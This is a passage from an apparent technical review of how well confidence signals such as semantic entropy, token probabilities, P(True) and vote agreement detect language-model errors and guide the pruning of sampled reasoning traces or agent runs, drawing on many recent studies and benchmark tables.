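| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

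Semantic entropy does poorly at detecting self-consistent errors largely because they are defined as errors on which all the samples agree. Correct answers did not have to meet this requirement, and some have positive entropy, so they look less certain than the errors. If all the errors and nine tenths of the correct answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.45.

On SciQ, the AUROC of average log-probability for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.66 to 0.46. This fall is more informative than the one for semantic entropy because average log-probability does not measure agreement between samples. A model that repeats a wrong answer also tends to give its tokens high probability, so replacing semantic entropy with a token-level signal does little to restore error detection.

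Semantic entropy also does poorly on questions that tend to produce confident errors, even when the errors aren't selected for agreement. On *TruthfulQA*, a question set built around common human misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports mean semantic entropies of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but semantic entropy's AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on internal states.

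Instruction tuning may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the instruction-tuned ones, where thousands of errors had moved into the near-certain range. But Farquhar and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models, and semantic entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.790. They sampled at a temperature of 1, while the stability test in *The Alignment Paradox* used 0.7, and a lower temperature makes samples agree more often.

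Sampling settings can change how uncertain a model appears to be about a single answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with half a billion parameters that chose the wrong option, D, with a token entropy of zero. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). The two measurements can't describe the same distribution, because a model that is certain of D would give D every time. The samples probably came from a higher temperature or a different prompt. A search that prunes uncertain answers would keep this one if it used token entropy and drop it if it used semantic entropy.

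Tan and colleagues also counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. They therefore made fewer errors overall, but semantic entropy could not detect a larger share of them. All nine models date from 2024, so we don't know whether this trend continues in much stronger models. Reasoning before answering may increase the undetected share further, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent across samples.

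### Reading the answer with a second model

Self-consistent errors often differ between models. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, only 9.6 per cent led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a cross-model probe. They feed the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's internal state. If $s_M$ is the error score from the original model's probe and $s_V$ the score from the verifier's, the combined score is

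$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that works best on a separate set of validation questions.

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all four models and both question sets, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.08. It was larger, between 0.05 and 0.10, when the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other. This test is closer to an agent's situation, since its developers can't grade examples of every task in advance.

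Much of the gain may come from using a stronger model as the verifier. With Qwen2.5-7B as the original model, the best weight for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier was $\lambda=1$, which ignores the original model's probe. The AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.869. A Llama verifier with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845, so a smaller model with different training can also add information. The Llama verifier's smaller gain is more relevant to a developer whose agent already runs on the strongest available model. Both probes need access to internal states and a supply of graded answers.

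### Confident errors on questions that a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that the same model can answer correctly, rather than errors it may repeat because it never learned the right answer. After showing the model three example questions with answers, they asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers matched the reference answer, they treated the model as knowing it. They then put the question in a different setting, such as a message in a child's voice about a school project, and looked for greedy answers that were now wrong.

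The experiments used Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three measures of certainty:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens
- semantic entropy

For each measure, Simhi and colleagues chose the cutoff that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for this, which made the cutoff stricter than the natural proportions would have. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were still above the cutoff.

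One of the two settings in that work used prompts with deliberate spelling mistakes, which could themselves have caused the errors. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added 56 ordinary prompts, which human raters found more neutral than prompts designed to manipulate a model. Even a prompt asking for truthful and meticulously accurate responses could produce errors. Given that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered that Greenland's national animal was the Arctic fox, although it had earlier correctly named the polar bear.

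*HACK* also checks whether six correct answers out of six are a reasonable test of knowledge. It uses steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while the model generates an answer. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions the models had answered correctly all six times, compared with 5 to 7 per cent on questions where all six answers had been wrong.

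The models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 14 per cent of the questions they knew, depending on the model, question set and prompt. With the ordinary prompts, 9 to 43 per cent of those errors were above the certainty cutoff. Measured by first-token probability, the base Mistral model was confident in 18 per cent of its errors on TriviaQA and 40 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Given its error rates, it was confidently wrong on roughly 1 per cent of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 4 per cent of the Natural Questions ones.

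Any imperfect signal leaves some errors above the best cutoff, so these percentages alone do not show that confident errors are a distinct kind. Comparing prompts gives better evidence. On Natural Questions, the base Mistral model's confident errors under two kinds of prompt overlapped by 41 per cent on average (shared errors as a fraction of all those in either set), compared with 14 per cent for randomly chosen sets of its errors of the same size. Confident errors are therefore more likely than other errors to recur when the wording changes, although most still do not appear under both prompts. A search that varies the wording could produce the right answer, but a rule that keeps only the most confident attempt might then discard it.

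Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined persistence more directly by asking each question in up to 30 paraphrases. They call an error a confabulation if no paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting produces a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues used the word to mean nearly the opposite, so "persistent error" is clearer here. A persistent error need not be self-consistent, because the model can give a different wrong answer each time.

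With Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, persistent errors made up 36 per cent of incorrect responses when the instructions asked only for an answer. They made up 4 per cent when one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", because most had become admissions of uncertainty. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, 34 per cent of persistent errors in the first case and 50 per cent of the few that remained in the second. These averages are rough because the detectors varied widely. In both cases, the detectors gave their highest average error scores to questions on which the model admitted uncertainty. A pruning rule based on such a detector would therefore tend to drop a run in which the agent admits it does not know, which in the flight-booking example is the run that avoids buying the wrong ticket.

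### When every sample has the same meaning

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, object that semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on TriviaQA and a Chinese question set. Among the questions where all of its samples agreed, Qwen was wrong on 44 per cent of the Chinese questions and 25 per cent of the TriviaQA questions. ERNIE was wrong on 23 and 14 per cent, respectively.

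Ma and colleagues propose going back to the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For a token $j$ with logit $z_j$,

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

This conversion discards the overall level of the logits. With only two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 7 give the same probabilities as logits of 22 and 17, namely 0.993 and 0.007. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits can indicate that the model has had more training on similar material, and that the lost level may help detect errors.

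Their measure, semantic energy, averages the negative logits of the tokens in each answer and adds up the results within a group of meaning. For a group $c$ among $n$ samples, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$,

$$U(c)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}.$$

Lower energy means more certainty.

On questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every question gets the same score. Semantic energy reached 0.59 to 0.67 on these questions. Over all questions, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81, which is 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. Logits therefore contain some information that probabilities lose, but too little to make a unanimous answer trustworthy. Even at an AUROC of 0.67, a unanimous wrong answer gets a more certain score than a unanimous right one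 in a third of comparisons.

The theory behind the measure is also incomplete. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which semantic energy relies on. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits resemble an energy only because of indirect constraints, such as how developers initialise and regularise the network.

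### How often frontier models guess

Apart from GPT-4 in the biography test, all these entropy results come from open-weight models, most of them much weaker than current frontier models. For frontier models there are regular figures on a related behaviour, which is giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

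$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate excludes correct answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 50 per cent.

In autumn 2026 two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. Other leading models guessed far more often. Artificial Analysis reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026) and 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026), both at maximum effort.

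These rates measure guessing, not entropy. A model can guess when its probabilities are divided among several answers, and resampling would then show that it was guessing. It can also give the same wrong answer every time. The rate counts both cases equally, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's failures have low entropy.

### From questions to runs

An AUROC over single questions pools results across problems. It differs especially sharply from a within-problem measure when the score is semantic entropy, because semantic entropy describes a whole set of samples. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name a solid with five flat faces, and it answers "pentagon" six times and "pentahedron", which is correct, four times. The entropy is 0.67, a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. But all ten samples share that score, so a search cannot use it to choose among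 them. The search has to use something else, such as the size of each group, and here the larger group is wrong.

Pruning does harm when wrong attempts at a task look more certain than right ones, and tests that grade one answer per question cannot show how often that happens. Self-consistent errors are not the main danger for selection, since no pruning rule can change the outcome when every attempt is wrong. They do harm because the agent gets no signal to look further, for example by asking the customer or trying a different approach.

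Token-level scores differ between samples, so a search could rank attempts by them. But the tests in this section score only one short answer per question, and *HACK* and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* use the probability of a single token. An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to the decision that determines success, along with tool results that can change its course. AUROC on trivia therefore does not show whether pruning runs by confidence will work.

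## Repeated sampling of the same problem

An experimenter can estimate the survival chances $t$ and $f$ by drawing many samples from a model on one problem, finishing them all and grading each one. Several researchers have done this with exam questions. Their samples are reasoning traces that end in a short answer, so they are much longer than the trivia answers in most entropy tests, but they involve no tools or actions.

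### When the most common answer is wrong

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 64 times. A majority vote over the 64 answers was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. Majority voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

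Both results are possible because voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly on each of six questions, and most often gives the same wrong answer to each. On each of four other questions, it has a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Single samples are right 36 per cent of the time. A vote over many samples gets the six questions wrong and the four right, so overall accuracy rises to 40 per cent even though accuracy on the six falls from 20 per cent to zero.

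Voting also selects runs by confidence, measured by agreement between samples. It keeps the runs that share the most common answer and discards the rest. When that answer is wrong, voting discards any correct runs.

One remedy is to vote only on questions where an easily computed signal indicates that voting will help. Someone who knew the right answers could choose the best number of samples for each question and gain roughly 10 to 14 points over single samples. Bahuguna tested two rules that don't require knowing the answers. One accepts the most common answer among eight samples if at least three quarters of them agree. The other accepts the most common of four answers if their mean token entropy is low. Otherwise, both rules use the full vote. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with always voting.

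Even strong agreement was a weak sign of correctness. At least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed on 59 questions, and the shared answer was right on 52.5 per cent of them. Llama reached the same level of agreement on 35 questions and was right on 28.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Qwen's result is more informative because Llama was barely above chance on the whole test.

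### Confidence in the chain and at the answer

A weakness of mean token entropy on such questions is that the answer token barely affects it. Qwen's reasoning chains averaged 602 tokens, and only one is the letter of the chosen option. In a subsample of 2,560 chains, the mean entropy was 0.2232 over the whole chain, 0.2237 over everything except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer. If the answer token went from complete certainty to an even split between four options, the mean over 602 tokens would rise by only $\ln 4/602 = 0.002$.

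Bahuguna concludes that the average mostly measures fluency, meaning how predictable the wording is. The other 601 tokens may still matter, since the reasoning can go wrong at any of them.

Bahuguna then measured confidence at the answer token in 12,672 new samples from Qwen. The answer-token margin is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most probable other letter. A margin of 10 means the chosen letter is about 22,000 times as probable as the other letter. The comparison below uses the share of samples with a margin above 10.

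| Comparison | Share above 10, correct minus wrong samples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all questions | +0.0586 | +0.0160 to +0.0994 |
| Within a question, averaged over 186 questions | −0.0142 | −0.0501 to +0.0215 |

When answers to different questions are pooled, a large margin weakly predicts correctness. Among answers to the same question, Bahuguna found no detectable advantage for a large margin, and the upper end of the interval is about two percentage points. The pooled difference may reflect how hard the questions are.

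Even at the pooled rates, pruning at this cutoff would raise the correct share of samples only from 33.5 to 35.2 per cent, because it would keep 82.0 per cent of correct samples and 76.2 per cent of wrong ones. At the within-question rates, it would do about as well as discarding samples at random.

The margins are nearly always very large. On 69 questions that Bahuguna held out for a final test, samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to 1. The model therefore doesn't seem to be choosing between options when it writes the letter. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by then, and that answers differ between samples because the model wrote different chains of reasoning.

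This result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. An attempt to repeat it on a second model failed because 29 per cent of the outputs hit the token limit. Bahuguna also did not build a pruning rule from the margin. A rule that used only the margin's extreme values might reveal something that a comparison at one cutoff misses.

Zhou and colleagues got a more favourable result for the answer tokens. They used the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth, which may saturate less than the gap to the next option. For four of their five reasoning models, this score best separated right from wrong responses to the same question when they computed it on the answer alone, rather than the reasoning or the closing summary. The two results are compatible, because the answer can be the most informative part of a response and still give a weak signal.

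### How well confidence ranks attempts

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of within-problem discrimination. The study tested five open-weight reasoning models on one set of science problems and three of competition mathematics, usually with 128 samples per problem. The table gives each model's within-problem AUROC, averaged over the four benchmarks. Self-certainty is closely related to token confidence and is averaged here over the whole trace.

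| Model | Self-certainty | Tail confidence | P(True) | Stated confidence | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

For four of the five models, the token-level signals rank attempts slightly to moderately better than chance, so pruning by them should help a little on average. For Ministral3-14B they rank attempts worse than chance, with self-certainty, tail confidence and P(True) all below 0.5 on each of the four benchmarks. A search that pruned this model's less certain traces would tend to keep the wrong ones. Some benchmarks have few problems, so individual figures are noisy, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to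 be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also found large differences between models when they compared four token-level measures of certainty on mathematics and science questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were near chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. They all did comparatively well for Gemma 4-E4B. For both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma model, negative entropy and the log-probability of the top token were near or below chance, though the other two measures, computed from the same distributions, did better. For every model, all four measures were better at identifying easier questions than at identifying right answers to the same question.

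Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a method that uses early certainty to decide how many responses to generate for a question and late certainty to weight their votes. It reached 79.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.7 per cent for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 17.6 per cent as many tokens. The reduction in tokens came from judging questions early. A search that drops sibling runs early would be using certainty when it is least informative about which runs are right.

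The last column of the table shows prefix consistency, the method Iwase and colleagues propose. They cut off a reasoning trace after three quarters of its length, have the model generate the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. Correct answers were reproduced more often than wrong ones for every model and benchmark. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66 per cent of its correct answers and 22 per cent of its wrong ones.

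These two rates are $t$ and $f$ for a rule that keeps only the traces that reproduce their answer. If the rates held on a problem where 34 per cent of traces were correct, 60 per cent of the kept traces would be correct. The rule helps less when a model repeats its errors. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the same model reproduced 62 per cent of its wrong answers.

This result supports Bahuguna's view that the useful variation lies in the chain, and it shows that a search can get a better signal by generating extra text. Repeating the last quarter of a run would be harder for an agent. The search would need a copy of the environment from before the agent's later actions, and it could not rerun a payment to see whether the agent would make it again.

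### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot by comparing samples. Comparing reasoning models with other models usually cannot isolate this effect, because they also differ in training and size. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi therefore used Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing its weights. He tested the 8 and 32 billion parameter versions in both modes, plus four other open-weight models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

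Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, then

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five of eight samples are wrong and their answers are 7, 7, 7, 9 and 12. Then the index is $C=(3\times 2)/(5\times 4)=0.3$. It is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same, as in the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, and 0 if they are all different.

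Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons. The table's last two columns show the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were correct.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B, off → on | Collision index, 32B, off → on | Mostly wrong, 8B, off → on | Mostly wrong, 32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
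| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

With reasoning on, a model gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still gets wrong tend to be harder, which could by itself explain the rise in the index. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Several of the individual increases are within sampling error, so the evidence is mainly that all nine differences were in the same direction.

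With reasoning, the share of problems that the model mostly got wrong fell from an average of 37 to 14 per cent. On these problems, the spread of wrong answers can decide a vote. Reasoning therefore makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote on such problems, but leaves far fewer of them. The two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. With or without reasoning, voting over eight samples on MATH-500 closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100 per cent.

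A search that prunes by agreement faces the same trade-off. With reasoning on, most runs will be wrong on fewer tasks, but on those tasks the wrong runs will look more certain. Althoubi also suggests that agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment because errors were concentrated. Reasoning modes can't have caused that concentration, because neither of Bahuguna's models had one. But even with reasoning off, the index on GPQA Diamond was above 0.6, compared with 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

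### Weighting votes by confidence

If confidence separates right from wrong attempts, giving confident attempts more weight in a vote should improve the result. Althoubi tested six signals as weights, along with a score that combined all six, across eight model settings and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. None was significantly better than plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

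Weighted voting agreed with plain voting in 98.5 per cent of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time.

The direction of a signal could also depend on the reasoning mode. In the combined score for Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so higher confidence counted against an answer in reasoning mode. In the 32B model the weight was negative in both modes. These weights describe what log-probability adds beyond the other five signals, including agreement, so they do not show that log-probability alone would rank attempts backwards. Althoubi also fitted the scores across different problems and reports no error margins for the weights.

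Taubenfeld and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They sampled 30 responses per question from nine open-weight models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, on about 17,000 questions, and compared every right response with every wrong response to the same question. P(True) was higher for the right response in 62.3 per cent of these pairs, average log-probability in 59.0 per cent, and a stated rating from 0 to 100 in 56.1 per cent.

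To turn scores into votes, they gave response $i$ with confidence $c_i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how much confidence matters. A very large $T$ gives plain voting, and a very small $T$ gives all the weight to the most confident response. They tuned $T$ for each model and signal on a tenth of the data. With ten responses per question, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by 1.1 per cent in relative terms. Plain voting needed 18.6 responses to do as well.

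Much of the conflict with Althoubi's result comes from the size of the tests. Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled about 150,000 model-question pairs, enough to put the relative gain for P(True) between 0.96 and 1.10 per cent. Althoubi tested each combination separately on 83 to 500 problems. The average improvement on the 500-problem benchmark was 0.15 percentage points, or less than one problem, which is too small for a test of that size to distinguish from zero. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with a small benefit from weighting.

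The studies also differ in substance. Taubenfeld and colleagues got their best results from P(True), which requires an extra prompt, while most of Althoubi's signals came directly from the generated text and its probabilities. Tuning $T$ also mattered, since weighting by the 0-to-100 rating lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent when $T$ was fixed at 1.

Results also varied by model, and a signal that works on one model may fail on a later one from the same developer. P(True) ranked the correct response higher in 64 to 81 per cent of pairs for Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model from 2024. For Ministral3-14B, a newer reasoning model, Iwase and colleagues found that P(True) did slightly worse than chance on every benchmark.

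Weighting is also milder than pruning. Suppose three right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and five identical wrong ones have 0.6. If the scores are used as weights, the wrong answer wins 3.0 to 2.7. If the search first drops the less confident half, three right answers and one wrong one remain, and the right answer wins. If the confidences were swapped, dropping half would leave only wrong answers. Althoubi's experiment used only eight samples per problem and tested weighting, not filtering, so it does not establish how well pruning works.

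Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the most extreme form of pruning, keeping only the single response with the highest P(True). With ten responses, accuracy was 4.5 per cent lower than with plain voting, and about as good as a vote over five. Selecting by confidence was thus better than taking one response at random, but it discarded information in the other nine. With five responses, the loss was only 1.9 per cent, so having more candidates widened the gap between selecting by confidence and voting.

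### Stated confidence as readiness to act

A model's confidence rating may partly reflect what the model is about to do. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models, including closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3, answer questions and rate their confidence. In a second stage that the models had not been told about, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know".

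The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the log-probability of the answer predicted correctness better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In the reasoning models, the rating did better in four of seven comparisons.

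The gap could arise even if the rating is purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence falls below some level, its rating will predict very well whether it answers. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that log-probability could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The test assumes that log-probability captures most of the rating's information about correctness.

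Selecting by stated confidence could therefore favour flight-booking runs in which the agent is ready to pay. However, Kumaran's experiment compares single answers to different questions, so it does not show how ratings would rank several runs of the same booking.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts on questions with the same difficulty score, using nine benchmarks and four models. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 overall and 0.78 on agent tasks, which is evidence against the idea that it reflects only difficulty. But questions with the same score can still differ in features that make one harder for a particular model, and all attempts at one question share those features. Iwase and colleagues' figures for stated confidence within single problems were lower, ranging from 0.44 to 0.61.

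### Output length

The length effect that Lin and colleagues warn about can be large, as Althoubi's data show. On open-ended mathematics, shorter answers were more often right, and length alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.80. Counting words of hesitation such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. But longer answers contain more of these words, and the AUROC fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

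Much of length's predictive power probably comes from difficulty, since models write more on harder problems. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that on HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, solution length was often the signal that correlated most strongly with difficulty, while token entropy's correlation was weaker and more variable. This part of length's signal cannot help a search choose between sibling runs, because they all attempt the same problem.

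Length can still distort that choice if the confidence score depends on it. A flight-booking run in which the agent stops to ask about the date takes more steps than one that goes straight to payment, so a score that penalises long runs would penalise the agent for asking. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the confidence rule with one that keeps the shortest runs of each task. If the two rules do equally well, the confidence score is no better than a token count for choosing runs.

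## Experiments that discard low-confidence reasoning traces

Fu and colleagues' DeepConf method removes the less confident attempts, whereas a weighted vote still counts them. Experiments with DeepConf therefore test the pruning rule itself. As in the voting experiments, the attempts are independent reasoning traces without tools or actions.

### How DeepConf works

DeepConf scores a trace by its lowest group confidence, which is the average confidence over its least confident window of 2,048 tokens. A single low-confidence token hardly changes this average, but a long low-confidence passage lowers it. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply where phrases such as "wait", "however" and "think again" recur, and they link these passages to later errors.

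For each new problem, the method has five steps:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces, and the program scores them.
2. The program sets a stopping threshold from those scores. In the strict version, DeepConf-low, only the top 10 per cent of the warm-up traces pass, which is the best one or two. In DeepConf-high, 90 per cent pass.
3. The model writes more traces. If a trace's window average falls below the threshold, the program stops that trace and discards it.
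4. Each trace that finishes votes for its answer, with its confidence score as the weight.
5. The search ends when one answer has 95 per cent of the total weight, or when the number of traces reaches a limit such as 512.

Because the threshold comes from the same problem, each trace is compared only with other traces for that problem. But if the surviving traces agree on a wrong answer, the last step ends the search early and skips computation that might have exposed the mistake.

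Fu and colleagues also tested an offline version, which finishes every trace before discarding any. They generated 4,096 traces per problem, drew 512 of them, kept the most confident 10 or 90 per cent and took a weighted vote. They repeated the draw and vote 64 times. The tests covered five open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on four mathematics competitions, and three of those models on GPQA Diamond, making 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

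### Gains and losses from keeping a tenth

The table gives offline accuracy in per cent when the filter ranks traces by tail confidence, here the average confidence over a trace's last 2,048 tokens. AIME25 and HMMT25 are 2025 competitions with 30 problems each, so one problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Keep 90% | Keep 10% | Effect of keeping 10%, in problems |
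|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT25 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 | +4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME25 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT25 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 | −2.1 |
| Average of all 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 | |

Fractions of a problem appear because the vote on some problems changes from draw to draw. The 64 draws make each figure more precise for these 30 problems but give little evidence of how the method would do on 30 others. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect score on AIME25 reflects a gain of less than one problem. Only eight of the 20 mathematics combinations changed by more than one problem when a tenth of the traces was kept, with six gains and two losses.

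DeepSeek-8B accounts for about four fifths of the average gain of 1.5 points, and the other four models gained only 0.4 points on average. DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-8B have the same architecture but different later training, yet on AIME25 the filter raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy by 5.1 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 6.9. A developer therefore can't assume that a gain on one model will apply to a closely related one.

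Keeping 90 per cent of traces is much safer. Among the 23 combinations, the largest loss was 1.0 point and the largest gain was 3.2 points. But it discards so few traces that accuracy barely changes on average.

The choice of confidence score also affects accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25, keeping the top tenth of traces ranked by their lowest-confidence window gave 92.0 per cent, close to the majority vote. Ranking by mean confidence over the whole trace gave 80.3 per cent, a loss of almost four problems. For DeepSeek-8B on the same test, the whole-trace mean did better, with 84.3 per cent against 79.0 for the lowest window.

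Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare "confidently wrong" cases, in which confidence concentrates on an incorrect answer. With the lowest-window score, keeping a tenth of the traces lowered accuracy in eight of the 20 mathematics combinations, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. Such cases may still be rare, since a single problem is enough to produce the loss in most of these eight combinations.

Stopping traces early also saves computation. With a limit of 512 traces, DeepConf-low used 44 to 85 per cent fewer tokens than a full majority vote. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME25 to a gain of 7.8 points for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT25. DeepConf-high used 17 to 59 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the full vote. Pruning accounts for only part of the saving. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME24, a full vote used 355 million tokens, pruning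 reduced this to 151 million, and stopping at 95 per cent agreement reduced it to 78 million.

### What the vote reveals about surviving errors

These accuracy figures are for the final vote. They don't give the share of surviving traces that are wrong, though a change in the vote does provide some information about that share.

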